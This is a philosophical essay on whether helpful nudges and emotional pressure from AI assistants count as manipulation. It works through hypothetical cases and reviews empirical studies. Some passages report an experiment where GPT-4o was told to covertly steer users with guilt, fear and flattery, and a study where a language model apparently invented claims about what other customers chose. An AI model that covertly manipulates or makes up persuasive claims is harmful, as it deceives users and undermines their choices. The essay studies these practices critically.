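Governments, employers and shops have used nudges for years to steer people toward better choices. A nudge that succeeds leaves the person better off, so it is not manipulation under a definition that requires harm. Anyone who instead judges manipulation by process has to examine how each nudge works.

### Informing, reminding and using a bias

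Suppose the assistant in THE MENU is trying to get the user to order the fish. It could list the salt and calories in every dish. It could remind her that she has an early start tomorrow and sleeps badly after a heavy meal, which she knows but isn't thinking about. Or it could use a bias, for example by putting the fish in her basket and letting her take it out (inertia), calling it "90% fat-free" instead of "10% fat" (framing), or saying that most customers order it (conformity).

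Informing people looks the least manipulative, though choosing which information to give also steers them. Nutrition labels may lead people to choose food by health instead of taste. An assistant's reminder can also be selective, mentioning a user's early start but not the pizza she has been looking forward to all week. But in both cases, people get information relevant to their choice and can decide how much it matters.

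One way to tell these nudges apart is to ask whether each could also steer the shopper toward a worse choice. The assistant could put the cake in her basket as easily as the fish, and inertia would work just as well. It could not make a calorie count favour the cake without lying. The remark about other customers falls in between, because the assistant can truthfully make it only about a popular dish but can choose which group of customers to mention.

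The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that there is no consensus about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Some philosophers think a nudge can be manipulative and still justified. Definitions that require harm exclude cases where the justification is that the nudge helped the person, because under those definitions a helpful nudge is not manipulation.

### The argument that some influence is unavoidable

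Defenders of nudges point out that a doctor has to describe the odds somehow. She can give the survival rate or the death rate, and if she gives both, she has to say one first. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. If any presentation will push people one way or another, the defenders ask, why is it manipulative to choose one deliberately?

The argument fits THE EQUAL OPTIONS best, because a list has to have a first item. It fits THE SURGEON less well. The assistant had to choose some wording, but it could have given both figures and explained that they mean the same thing. In THE MENU, the assistant had to mention some dish first, but it did not have to say what most customers order.

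Critics reply with the example of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he cannot help bumping into people. He takes advantage of the crush to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse what Jones did. In the same way, the fact that people cannot avoid accidental influences does not by itself justify using such influences on purpose.

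Jones harms his rival, however, so the example does not test helpful influence, and someone who wants to keep the harm condition could say that the harm is the whole problem. Suppose instead that Jones sees a passenger absorbed in his phone and about to miss his stop, and bumps him out onto the right platform. The passenger is better off, but Jones could have said "Isn't this your stop?" Some bumping was inevitable in the crowd, but that doesn't explain why he didn't speak, and it is as irrelevant here as it was in the original story. The reply therefore does not depend on the harm, though it doesn't show that the helpful bump was wrong overall.

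A better defence of nudges is that the order of dishes on a menu influences people just as much when nobody chooses it. A designer who knows this can put the healthier dish first, put the less healthy one first, or leave the order to chance. If she leaves it to chance, many users will see the less healthy dish first. It is not obvious what they gain from this. They may benefit because nobody is using their habits to get a particular result out of them, but some of them will eat worse.

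This is a fairly good argument that the designer may put the fish first, but it leaves open whether doing so is manipulation. The argument is also much weaker when a better option is available. In THE EQUAL OPTIONS, a random order leaves the buyer no worse off and removes the deliberate push. In THE SURGEON, the assistant can explain both figures.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein say a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", rather than by the designer's idea of a good life. This is supposed to answer the charge of paternalism, because the designer serves the chooser's goals.

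Helen's dinner showed that the answer can depend on when one asks her. Another problem arises if she never learns of the influence. The user in THE MENU can judge her dinner, but she can't judge the remark's effect because she doesn't know she would otherwise have ordered something else. In practice the designer judges for her by guessing what she would say. The guess may be good, but the designer also chose the nudge.

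In a 2018 comment on the standard, Sunstein wrote that it gives a clear answer when people already have a definite preference that the nudge helps them satisfy, as a GPS does, or when the nudge helps them overcome a self-control problem. It gives no clear answer when people would be content with either of two options, or when the nudge itself produces the preference that they later report. In those cases, the standard allows nudges in opposite directions.

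THE EQUAL OPTIONS is designed to be a case of this last sort. The buyer would be content with either kettle, so the standard allows the assistant to favour whichever one earns the seller more. THE SURGEON may be another if the patient has no settled view about trading an early risk for a later benefit. He may be glad he had the operation, but he might have been just as glad to have refused it after hearing the death rate. The judgment about THE MENU depends on whether the user regards her usual dinner as a lapse or as what she likes.

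An endorsement test would ask people about the influence and not just about the result. That requires telling them about it.

### Telling people about the nudge

Experiments with defaults suggest that a nudge can still work when people know about it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that states which treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had a default answer. Some people learned about the default before they filled in the form, and others learned about it afterwards and could then change their answers. The default still influenced their choices.

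In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Hendrik Bruns and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment on contributions to reducing carbon emissions. Setting a default amount raised contributions. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, told others what it was for, and told a third group both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the default's effect.

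The lack of a significant difference does not prove that disclosure has no effect, and nobody's medical care depended on the first experiment. But if the results hold up, a designer who wants to use a default has little reason to hide it. The results are also a problem for the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. A disclosed default is not manipulation under that definition, yet people seem to respond to it much as they do to a hidden one.

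At least two explanations would produce the same contributions. People may keep a disclosed default because they understand it and don't mind it, in which case disclosure provides what an endorsement test requires. Or inertia may be stronger than knowledge, in which case disclosure has not made them freer.

Disclosing a frame tells a person something new about the options, while disclosing that a box was ticked in advance does not. To be open with the patient in THE SURGEON, the assistant would have to say that it chose "90% survive" over "10% die" because he would be more likely to agree. He would then have both figures, which is most of what a good explanation would have given him.

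### What an AI adds to a fixed nudge

A cafeteria arranges its shelves the same way for every customer, and anyone can see where the salad is. An AI assistant can look for a bias to exploit in a particular person, change its approach during the conversation, and try again the next day. Outsiders cannot easily check what it says to each user.

*BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022), a theoretical paper, proposes building AI systems that model human biases. It discusses what a system could do with each of 20 selected biases. A system might learn to place a decoy, a deliberately worse option that makes another option look better, or to spot decoys that others have placed. It might recognise when someone gives too much weight to immediate rewards, as Helen does, and help them resist.

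Gulati and colleagues say that casinos and advertisers use biases to manipulate people, and they want to move "from manipulation to collaboration". Some of their proposals would counteract a bias, for example by prompting users to look beyond the default. Others would use a bias, such as the wish to give socially approved answers, to nudge people toward better behaviour. The proposals that counteract a bias work differently from a casino, but those that use one differ mainly in their aim, so calling them collaboration has the same effect as requiring harm in the definition of manipulation.

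Evidence is mixed on whether finding each person's weaknesses makes influence much stronger. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies and notes that messages tailored to psychological traits can be more persuasive. But it also cites a study of political messages in which tailoring gave little consistent advantage because the generic messages were already persuasive.

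### AI-written nudges for shoppers

Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, tested nudges that a language model wrote for each shopper. They ran two randomized studies with 529 people in total, one about instant coffee and one about hotels in Vienna. Participants first stated their preferences, such as a dark roast or a pool, without knowing that the study was about sustainability. The system then offered four products that matched their most important preferences equally well, two of which had a verified green feature (sustainable packaging or an environmental certificate).

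Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a two-sentence explanation for each product. Each participant saw one of four versions:

| Version | What the explanation of a green product added | Chose a green product |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | Nothing about sustainability | 51% |
| Plain statement | The green feature, without comment | 54% |
| Framing | The good that the feature does, such as less landfill waste | 69% |
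| Social norm | That similar customers had chosen the product for this feature | 67% |

Half of the products were green, so 51% is about what chance would give. The plain statement made no significant difference. Compared with the plain statement, framing multiplied the odds of a green choice by 2.21 and the social norm multiplied them by 1.75, after adjustment for participants' characteristics. The results were similar for coffee and hotels. The last three versions all put a badge on green products, so the badge cannot explain the differences among them. However, the text alone had a markedly weaker effect in a pilot, and the choices were hypothetical.

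The experiment resembles THE EQUAL OPTIONS, because all four products suited the shopper about equally well. Reducing waste mostly benefits other people, so the nudge probably left many participants no better or worse off. Those who cared more about the environment were more likely to choose a green product anyway, and may have counted the result as a gain.

Average satisfaction with the choice was between 5.78 and 5.93 on a seven-point scale in all four versions. Roughly one shopper in six chose differently because of the framing or the social norm, but a satisfaction survey would not have revealed this. If "as judged by themselves" means only that people are happy with what they got, all four versions would have met the standard. Participants also found the choice easier when the explanation contained a nudge.

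It is unclear how much of this exploited a bias. The framing in THE SURGEON adds no information, but the framing here included information about the benefits of a certificate or a recyclable package. Someone who had never heard of the certificate may have learned a reason to care about it.

The social norm has a more serious problem. The researchers told the model to describe what similar customers had actually done, but the prompt contained only the product's features and the shopper's preferences, and the brand names were fictional. One published example says that customers had "widely chosen" a coffee for its recyclable packaging, which the model seems to have made up. The accuracy check, which 99.2% of the explanations passed, covered whether the product really had the green feature but not what other customers had done.

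The 67% is closer to evidence about white lies, and it is not evidence about THE MENU, where the remark is true. Under a definition that requires harm, these explanations would not be manipulation, because shoppers were no worse off. Under a test of process, they would fail because of the false claim, even if the framing passed. Halimeh and colleagues say that anyone who uses such explanations should be open about their persuasive aim, but they did not test what happens when shoppers know about it.

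### The same tactics with harmful and helpful aims

Shen and colleagues assigned 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to six groups. Each person asked GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and talked with it for five to ten turns. In two groups, the model gave neutral advice. In the other four, it had instructions to secretly guide the person toward an aim, which was harmful in two groups and prosocial in the other two. For each of the three types of advice, one of the two groups talked with a model that also had their personal profile, including their personality scores and values.

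The instructions for harmful and prosocial aims were the same except for the aim. At each turn the system offered the model three randomly chosen tactics, and the model could use one or none. The tactics included guilt, fear, flattery, defaults and claims that something is popular. The system tracked which tactics had already been used so that the model would vary them. Because the process stays the same while the aim changes, this is a much better comparison for the present question than most experiments offer.

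Participants rated a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. One statement was that investing more money, even at high risk, is generally beneficial. Ratings changed by 15.8 points on average, counting moves in either direction and including the people who got neutral advice. The odds of moving toward the harmful belief were about twice as high in the groups where the AI had a harmful aim (odds ratio 2.01).

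Shen and colleagues compared how well four language models could predict the change in a person's belief in conversations with harmful and prosocial aims. Three of the models did about equally well for both. Llama-3.1-70B did worse on conversations with a harmful aim because it overestimated how much people would change their minds. Shen and colleagues do not report whether harmful aims changed people's beliefs more than prosocial ones did.

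The researchers also had people rate a small sample of conversations for manipulation. The ratings separated all four groups with a hidden aim from the two neutral groups almost perfectly, so the raters evidently saw manipulation in the prosocial conversations too. The ratings are limited evidence, because the two trained raters had only 17 conversations in common, agreed moderately well (an alpha of 0.61) and followed the researchers' instructions.

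Their verdict fits the paper's taxonomy. Shen and colleagues first identify manipulation by features such as hiddenness and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and only then judge whether the influence was right or wrong. In that second step, they distinguish what is good for the person from what is good for society. Steering someone away from a considered personal choice may help the population and still be paternalistic toward that person.

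### Repeated nudges and real markets

Neither experiment followed people over time. If the framing effect in the shopping study held for a weekly purchase, it would change about 9 of 52 choices a year (0.18 × 52). The real number is probably much lower. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found that trials by government nudge units, covering over 23 million people, showed substantially weaker effects than published studies suggest. Maier and colleagues found no evidence of an average effect after correcting published research for its bias toward positive results. People may also get used to a nudge or begin to resent it. Halimeh and colleagues cite evidence that nudging in recommender systems can lower users' opinion of the system's quality and their intention to keep using it.

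*The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) presents an economic model in which a more effective helpful nudge can lead a company to exploit its customers more. In one example, a lender offers two loans, one with fixed repayments and one with low minimum repayments and the option to repay early. A naive borrower takes the flexible loan expecting to repay early, but pays only the minimum and owes more interest than she expected. A sophisticated borrower foresees this and takes the fixed loan.

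Becoming sophisticated takes time and attention, so people do it only if the loss they would avoid outweighs the effort. Worse terms bring the lender more from each naive customer (the *depth* of exploitation), but they also give more customers a reason to become sophisticated, which leaves fewer to exploit (its *reach*). This tradeoff limits how bad the lender makes its terms, which protects even people who never become sophisticated.

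Now add a nudge that gets some borrowers to act on their long-term preferences, for instance by actually repaying early. If the number of naive customers were otherwise fixed, the nudge would help consumers. When customers can wise up, it has two opposite effects:

1. Worse terms become less profitable. Borrowers who will really repay early choose the same loan as the naive ones, and the distortions that exploit naive borrowers reduce what the lender can earn from them.
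2. Losing a naive customer becomes less costly. The lender has to distort the loan more to exploit people as deeply as before, so a naive customer is not worth as much more than a sophisticated one.

A hypothetical example shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose that for every 60 naive customers, slightly worse terms would make 3 stop being naive and would earn the lender an extra 0.50 from each of the other 57. Before the nudge, the lender loses 12 on each customer who stops being naive. Worsening the terms would gain it 57 × 0.50 = 28.50 and lose it 3 × 12 = 36, so it leaves them alone. After the nudge, the extra profit per naive customer falls to 0.45, but the loss on each customer who stops being naive falls to 8. Worsening the terms would now gain the lender 25.65 and lose it 24, so it makes them worse. If the loss had fallen only to 10, the lender would have left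 the terms alone.

Balzer and Young show that contract terms can get bad enough to leave consumers worse off overall. Their result is theoretical and assumes a monopolist that can write almost any contract. They do not claim that this happens whenever a nudge works.

A harm condition would not cover this damage. The borrower who repays early because of the nudge is better off, and the people who lose may be other customers, whom the nudge never influenced. Dropping the condition would not help, because the model does not specify whether the nudge is manipulative. A nudge that worked by honest explanation could have the same result. Balzer and Young find that making it easier for people to understand their own mistakes can backfire too. If the help mainly reaches those who would have recognized their mistakes most readily, the customers who remain naive are less likely to react to worse terms,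 and the company can exploit them more.

They also describe *cognitive moral hazard*, in which people who expect protection later have less reason to learn to protect themselves now, and the company often responds by exploiting them more deeply. Similarly, users of an AI assistant that reliably nudges them out of their mistakes might have less reason to learn to notice those mistakes, which would matter whenever they dealt with a seller without the assistant's help.

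## Emotional pressure toward a goal the user has stated

The runner in THE COACH asked for help with running, whereas the shoppers in the nudge experiments never asked anyone to steer them toward greener coffee. His case is the hardest one for people who count helpful influence as manipulation, because he has said what he wants and he gets it. They can object only to how the assistant got him to run.

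How strong that objection is depends on what he agreed to. Suppose the assistant always says what it says in THE COACH, and he always feels guilty and goes running. Only his instructions change:

- He asked for a plan to run three times a week until spring, and nothing more.
- He also asked the assistant to push him if he tried to get out of a run.
- He asked it to make him feel guilty, because guilt is what works on him.
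- He asked for guilt in January, but now he says he wants to stop.

### Agreeing to the goal and agreeing to the guilt

A runner who asked only for a plan has agreed to a goal, but not to every means of reaching it. Similarly, someone who asks a friend to help her save money hasn't agreed to let the friend hide her bank card. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, make a similar distinction for software that recommends films or posts. They argue that people have preferences about what may change their preferences, and generally welcome changes they start themselves, by learning or trying things. They count a deliberate change from outside as manipulation if the person hasn't permitted it, even if it isn't hidden. So the assistant manipulates this runner, even though it openly pursues his own goal.

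One could reply that asking for a training plan implies agreement to whatever trainers normally do. That agreement covers reminders. It might even cover guilt if he had chosen an app famous for it, since people who hire a notoriously harsh trainer have little reason to complain about harshness. It is less plausible that it covers guilt from a general-purpose assistant that had been polite until the fourth week.

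The runner who asked for a push agreed to some pressure, but he didn't say how much or what kind. He surely agreed to a blunt reminder of what he said in January. Telling him that people who give up always regret it goes too far, because that is false, and a request for pressure isn't naturally a request for false statements. Tone can also go beyond what someone agreed to. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of how people react to different styles of chatbot feedback, some participants disliked a chatbot that challenged their decisions. One found it strange that the chatbot questioned a decision not to vote. Another was startled by its "aggression" and said, "Offering better choices is one thing, offering them with that attitude was new."

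If the runner specifically asked to be made to feel guilty, he agreed to the means as well as the end. For Carroll and colleagues, his agreement makes the influence persuasion rather than manipulation. On Noggle's account, excessive guilt is a mistake even if the runner asked for it, so the assistant still manipulates him, but with his permission. This seems the more natural description. If a man asks his brother to hide his cigarettes and lie about where they are, the brother still lies to him, though the man can't complain about it.

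A user's permission to apply emotional pressure has limits. A runner who asks an assistant to make him feel guilty about missed runs probably doesn't expect it to bring up his late father, who always wanted him to be fitter.

In all three versions he goes running and is better off, so a definition that requires harm classifies them all the same way. It can't distinguish the man who asked for the guilt from the man who got it without asking, though this is the main difference between them.

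### When the runner wants to stop

The last version raises the problem of binding oneself in advance. The usual example is Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore whatever he said while the Sirens sang. Whether the runner's January request works the same way depends on what he now wants to stop.

If he wants to keep running without the guilt, he still has the goal but no longer agrees to the method, and the assistant has no excuse for continuing to use it. If he only wants to skip a run on a wet Tuesday, this is the situation he had in mind when he made his request in January, and the case for honoring that request is strongest. If he wants to drop the plan altogether, he may have learned something since January, for instance that running hurts his knee or that he hates it. Pressing him then serves a goal he no longer has. In all three cases, he might tell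 the assistant only "I don't feel like it."

People are also poor at predicting their own resolve. In *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021), users of HabitLab, software that helps people spend less time on distracting websites, chose weaker regimens over time but expected to strengthen them again soon. A runner who promises to start again next week may well believe it. This tendency is some reason both to hold him to his January request and to doubt that the request was realistic.

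Asking the runner every time whether he still wants the pressure would avoid guesswork but might drive him away. The HabitLab researchers varied how often the software asked users how difficult their regimen should be. Significantly more users stayed when it asked on a quarter of their visits than when it asked on every visit, and many people said they had uninstalled it because of the questions. As a compromise, the runner could agree in January that any later request to stop takes effect if he repeats it the next morning, so at worst he would feel unwanted guilt for one evening.

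### When guilt or fear fits

The guilt in THE COACH is out of proportion by stipulation. If the assistant stopped exaggerating, the guilt might just be a reason that the runner feels strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan is perhaps not manipulation. Skipping a run isn't immoral, so it is less obvious that the runner has anything to feel guilty about.

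Peng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *When guilt works*, describe guilt as a response to seeing that one's behaviour falls short of one's moral or social standards. Usually somebody else has suffered, but here the only possible victim is the runner. *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (2025) defends the idea that people can owe something to themselves and that others may hold them to it, as friends do when one of them drinks too much. The paper argues that an AI system that never calls out excessive drinking may let a user come to preventable harm. It adds that people are accountable for breaking a norm only if they are responsible for breaking it.

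On this view, guilt doesn't fit if the runner has flu. If he is merely comfortable on the sofa, a little guilt does fit, because he is breaking a resolution he still cares about, and pointing this out gives him a reason to go. The guilt no longer fits once it is too strong for the lapse, or once it is about what kind of person he is rather than what he did. Peng and colleagues use the latter point to distinguish guilt, which concerns behaviour a person can change, from shame, which concerns character. Telling the runner that he had planned to run today invites guilt, while telling him that he is a quitter invites shame and, after one missed run, is also untrue.

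Fear can fit in the same way, as it does when a smoking warning makes a smoker as worried as he ought to be.

On Klenk's account, an emotional appeal can be manipulative even when the emotion is fitting. An assistant might use proportionate guilt only because it works, and would switch to exaggerated guilt if that worked better. This assistant disregards whether it is showing the runner his reasons, so it manipulates him even when the guilt is fitting. He can't tell this from a single message, but a developer could test for it by having simulated users refuse a fitting appeal and checking whether the assistant escalates.

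### The friend and the abusive partner

The closest human parallel is the encyclopedia's example of Tonya, whose friend Irving manipulates her out of returning to an abusive partner. He might, for example, exaggerate how upset her sister would be if she went back.

The case for Irving is that he protects a decision Tonya made herself, and that she would have less say over her own life if she went back. The encyclopedia compares him to a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up careers and teaches her to reflect critically. The student never chose that goal, so the teacher can appeal only to the autonomy the student gains afterwards, while Irving can also appeal to Tonya's earlier choice.

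The case against Irving is that Tonya does not direct herself that evening. She stays away because of a feeling he produced to keep her away. The tactic also seems pro tanto wrong, since he should have persuaded her honestly if he could. But Tonya ends up with more autonomy, which is awkward for people who think that manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy. They can accept that Irving did nothing wrong in any respect, or they can say that he undermined her autonomy for an evening but strengthened it for years, which makes the tactic wrong in one respect but justified overall. Some philosophers reject this second answer because it adds up autonomy over a lifetime. They think it is wrong to undermine people's autonomy even to give the same people more of it later.

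Sarah Buss (2005) doubts that manipulation undermines autonomy, because manipulated people still make their own choices and the manipulator usually relies on their doing so. A common reply is that false beliefs and pressure make it harder for people to achieve the ends they have chosen, even if they can still choose. This reply doesn't apply well to Irving or the fitness assistant, whose pressure makes it easier for Tonya and the runner to achieve their chosen ends. A critic of Irving and the assistant needs an objection that applies even when the pressure helps, such as Massimo Renzo's claim that manipulating people toward their own goal still imposes an end on them.

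Tonya's case supports the assistant in THE COACH less than it first seems to. The runner risks only being less fit in spring. Irving might also need his tactic only once or twice, whereas the assistant can use its own three times a week. Each repetition weakens the claim that pressure undermines self-direction briefly but supports it overall. A man who runs only when an app makes him feel bad has kept to his plan but hasn't learned to do so on his own. Repetition may matter even more for Tonya. According to the encyclopedia, tactics such as gaslighting may make people more vulnerable to further manipulation. If her partner used them, even a well-meaning friend who manipulates her is exploiting a weakness that the partner created.

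### What guilt, shame and streaks do to users

In the cases so far, the guilt has always worked. Peng and colleagues combined 26 studies of guilt appeals, with 7,512 participants, and found a small average effect on outcomes ranging from feelings and attitudes to behaviour (g = 0.19, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28). If the scores follow a bell curve, a person who received the guilt appeal would score higher than one who did not about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the appeal had no effect. They also cite experiments suggesting that an explicit demand to make amends can make people feel coerced. But guilt appeals usually concern harm to someone else, as in charity adverts, so the result may not apply to a man who has missed a run.

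Guilt looks less useful in a study of people pursuing their own goal. Hagerman, Onu and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological and behavioral responses to daily weight gain*, followed 50 women who had spent about eight and a half months in a weight-loss programme. For five days, the women answered one survey after their morning weigh-in and another at night, while an app and a fitness band recorded their calorie tracking and exercise. They had gained weight at 45.2% of the weigh-ins, and on those days they reported more guilt and shame. Each additional point on the ten-point guilt and shame scale was associated with 35.6% lower odds of tracking calories that day. More guilt and shame was also associated with less exercise.

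The feeling came before the behaviour, but something else, such as a stressful week, could have caused both. The women's guilt also came from a number on a scale rather than from anyone pressing them, and the researchers measured guilt and shame together. Still, if the runner reacts as these women did, the assistant's message could make him less likely to run on the days when he is struggling.

Complaints from users of commercial apps are consistent with this. *Living well?* (Sheen, Porter and colleagues, 2025) collected 58,881 posts on X about five fitness apps and kept the 13,799 that a word list classed as negative. Reminders to log meals annoyed some users and made others ashamed of what they had eaten. Some gave up after missing a target, while others kept going because they felt bad. Because the study kept only negative posts, it shows what kinds of harm occur but not how common they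 are.

Smaller studies describe similar reactions:

- *A systematic search and review focusing on the influence of health-tracking technologies* cites a survey of 95 people in which almost half reported guilt caused by the persuasive design of apps, social isolation and a feeling that the app controlled them.
- In *Understanding the Role of Healthy Eating and Fitness Mobile Apps*, which concerns young people, 41 respondents reported negative experiences. Fifteen described obsessive counting or logging, and one wrote of "constant guilt".
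- *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (2022) examines the language app Duolingo through interviews and users' posts. Its researchers counted self-recrimination only where users clearly said that extreme guilt had damaged their well-being. One user described weeks of paralysis.
- Participants in *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours* reported extreme negative emotions, and also motivation from "negative" messages. The harm occurred even when they used the apps to eat more or to recover.

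The eating disorder study also shows a weakness in relying on the user's stated goal. Someone with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for help to eat less, and may also ask to be made to feel guilty, but her agreement to the goal and the method does not make the goal good for her.

A streak, the count of consecutive days on which a user has done something, puts pressure on people without any message. Silverman and Barasch (2023), in *On or Off Track*, studied how streaks affect people's later choices. Their summary for INSEAD Knowledge, which describes seven experiments with more than 4,000 participants, mainly concludes that streaks motivate people until they are broken. Sheen and colleagues quote a post about a user who missed a day when three days short of a 100-day streak, which reset the counter to zero. Zero is an accurate count of consecutive days, but it makes 97 days out of 98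 look like a complete failure.

A chatbot can hold people to their goals more gently. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who set goals with a chatbot felt more accountable than people who answered a written questionnaire on similar topics (d = 0.43) and than a control group (d = 0.68). This feeling explained part of the chatbot's effect on progress compared with the questionnaire (indirect effect = 0.15, 95% CI 0.04 to 0.31). The chatbot also improved progress compared with the control group, but no single factor that the researchers measured explained why. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that asks follow-up questions and invites later check-ins can feel like someone to answer to.

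Feeling answerable to a chatbot may involve a separate mistake. If the runner goes out because he would hate to let the assistant down, he presumably feels guilty toward something that isn't hurt if he stays home. The assistant in THE COACH at least tells him that he is letting *himself* down.

In interviews, users of *Bloom* (2025), an exercise app with a language model as coach, said the coach's supportive tone made them enjoy exercise more and treat themselves more kindly. This is only their own explanation. But if support works about as well as guilt, an assistant has little excuse for using guilt unasked, even to promote the user's own goal.

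### The endorsement test

An endorsement test asks whether the person would approve of the influence if they fully understood it. Ashton and Franklin propose something like this for recommender systems. If a system could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could ask the user before showing it, much as film ratings warn people before they watch. It could also show users what it has inferred about them and let them correct those inferences, for example by saying that a run of 1970s musicals was an anomaly.

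The proposal relies on the idea of a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. The runner may dislike running and wish that he liked it. Ashton and Franklin think only meta-preferences can separate welcome changes in preference from unwelcome ones. They therefore criticise penalising a recommender for "unnatural" shifts in preference, since a user may want the shift. They also say meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat now without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness may change that wish too.

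The runner who asked for guilt readily approved of it in January, before he knew how it would feel on a rainy day when he already felt like a failure. He might have approved of a supportive coach just as readily.

A user who approves afterwards has experienced the pressure, but his approval is easy to misread. He may be glad in spring that he ran and still resent how the assistant made him do it, so anyone measuring approval would have to ask about the method separately. They would also have to find the people who quit. Suppose 100 runners start with a coach that uses guilt, 40 delete it because they can't stand it, and 54 of the remaining 60 say in spring that they approve. The developer can report 90% approval, although only 54 of the 100 who started said they approved.

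The main difficulty is that the influence may itself cause the user to approve of it. After three months of hearing that he is letting himself down, the runner may come to believe that he is weak and does nothing unless someone shames him. He will then sincerely say that he needs the guilt. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and then change the preferences with the user's full approval, but they leave open how easy this would be. They also allow preferences about meta-preferences, and so on, but a system that can change one level may be able to change the next.

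Requiring the person's approval both before and after would catch some of these cases, such as the assistant that soothed Alice into eating badly, because she would have been horrified by that at the start. But it would also rule out some influence that people are right to be grateful for. A man with a drinking problem might refuse beforehand to let anyone press him into treatment and be thankful a year later.

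A developer could test for manufactured approval by randomly assigning runners to a supportive coach or one that uses guilt. After a few weeks without either coach, both groups could say which kind they would want. If the guilt group wanted guilt much more often, the coaching must have changed their minds. But the approval rates would look the same whether those runners had learned that guilt suits them or the coaching had lowered their opinion of themselves. Telling these apart requires examining how the coach changed their minds, so an endorsement test can't replace a process condition.

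## Why manipulation that helps someone may still be wrong

Suppose the assistant in THE MENU did manipulate the user, because of how its remark worked on her. That doesn't settle whether it did anything wrong. The most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it harms people. Manipulators take their targets' money, keep partners in abusive relationships, or gain political power that voters might otherwise refuse them. But if harm to the target is the only thing wrong with manipulation, then manipulating someone for her own good is not wrong in any respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers, if any, defend this view. For example, pointing out that nudges help people does not end the debate about whether nudges are wrong.

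### If nobody is worse off, who can complain?

That alone does not refute the harm view, since the people arguing about nudges could be mistaken. The best case for the view is short:

1. An act wrongs someone only if that person could reasonably complain about it.
2. People can reasonably complain about an act only if it left them worse off.
3. The user of THE MENU ended up better off.

So the assistant did not wrong her, and it is hard to think of anybody else it could have wronged. Kate Manne, who thinks that even well-meant manipulation is almost always a bad idea, accepts something close to the second premise. In *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, presented at a 2012 workshop at Bowling Green State University, she writes that we are not used to thinking that one person has a claim against another who has not damaged her interests.

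The premise looks weaker in other cases. Suppose a lodger reads his landlady's diary, tells nobody and puts it back where he found it. She loses nothing, but she could surely complain if she found out. A defender of the harm view might answer that reading people's diaries usually leads to harm, so it is worth having a general rule against it.

Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives a similar reason for objecting to manipulation, alongside Kantian reasons about dignity and autonomy. Manipulators replace people's choices with their own, though they probably know less about those people's circumstances than the people themselves do. This is a good reason to distrust manipulators, but it does not apply equally to every case. The assistant in THE SURGEON knows more than the patient about the operation, though less about how he would trade an early risk against later years. If an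 assistant reliably knew what was good for each user, Sunstein's point about knowledge would give it no reason not to manipulate them.

### A choice that was the person's to make

According to the argument from autonomy, competent adults have authority over certain choices, such as what they eat and which operations they have. Someone who manipulates them into such a choice takes over that authority, which is wrong in at least one respect even if the choice turns out well. The argument applies to THE SURGEON, where the assistant in effect picked the operation and then obtained the patient's agreement.

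Buss's objection that manipulated people still make their own choices is hard to accept in medicine, where most ethicists think manipulation can invalidate a patient's consent. If the patient in THE SURGEON made a choice that was fully their own, so did another patient whom the same wording led to accept a worse operation. Buss would have to say that both patients' consent was valid, or that it was invalid for some reason other than a loss of autonomy.

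Buss's second objection is stronger. She rejects the common assumption that an autonomous person would refuse to be manipulated, because she thinks manipulation is pervasive in human life and often benign or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love. People who are courting flatter each other, hide their bad moods and wait a day before replying, and few of them would prefer a partner who did none of this.

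Defenders of autonomy can accept the example and say that manipulation is not wrongful if an autonomous person would agree to it. But this changes the argument, because wrongness then depends on whether the person would accept the influence. The user of THE MENU might or might not accept it from a food-ordering assistant.

The importance of the choice also seems to matter. Most people would mind losing control over an operation much more than over a dinner. So the argument from autonomy counts more heavily against the assistant in THE SURGEON than against the one in THE MENU, even though the patient in THE SURGEON probably gains the most from the influence.

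### People as things to operate

Mills's observation that manipulators treat reasons as levers suggests an argument that manipulation is wrong even when it helps the person. People can respond to reasons, and respecting them requires treating them as people who can. A manipulator looks for whatever will move someone, and so treats that person like a device.

Accurate information can also be used to manipulate. Manne's example is the laws in some American states that require women to view an ultrasound image before an abortion. She objects that these laws use a truthful image to change a decision the woman has already made rather than to help her make it. Supporters of the laws would presumably say that the image informs the decision. Such a defence is harder to make in THE SURGEON, because the assistant chose one true figure for its effect when it could have given both.

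Kant is the usual source for the idea that we must not treat people as things. Thomas Hill reads Kant's discussion of respect as implying that we should reason with others rather than manipulate them. But Kant has a very intellectual picture of rational agency. If respect means treating people as that kind of agent, any appeal to emotion may seem disrespectful, including most of what friends do to cheer each other up.

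Massimo Renzo's version avoids some of this difficulty. On his view, a manipulator uses the target's ability to decide and makes her deliberation part of the manipulator's plan. He argues that this applies even when the plan is for her benefit, because someone who manipulates her into reaching her own goal still imposes an end on her, namely that she reach it. Such a manipulator cares about her happiness but doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue her goal.

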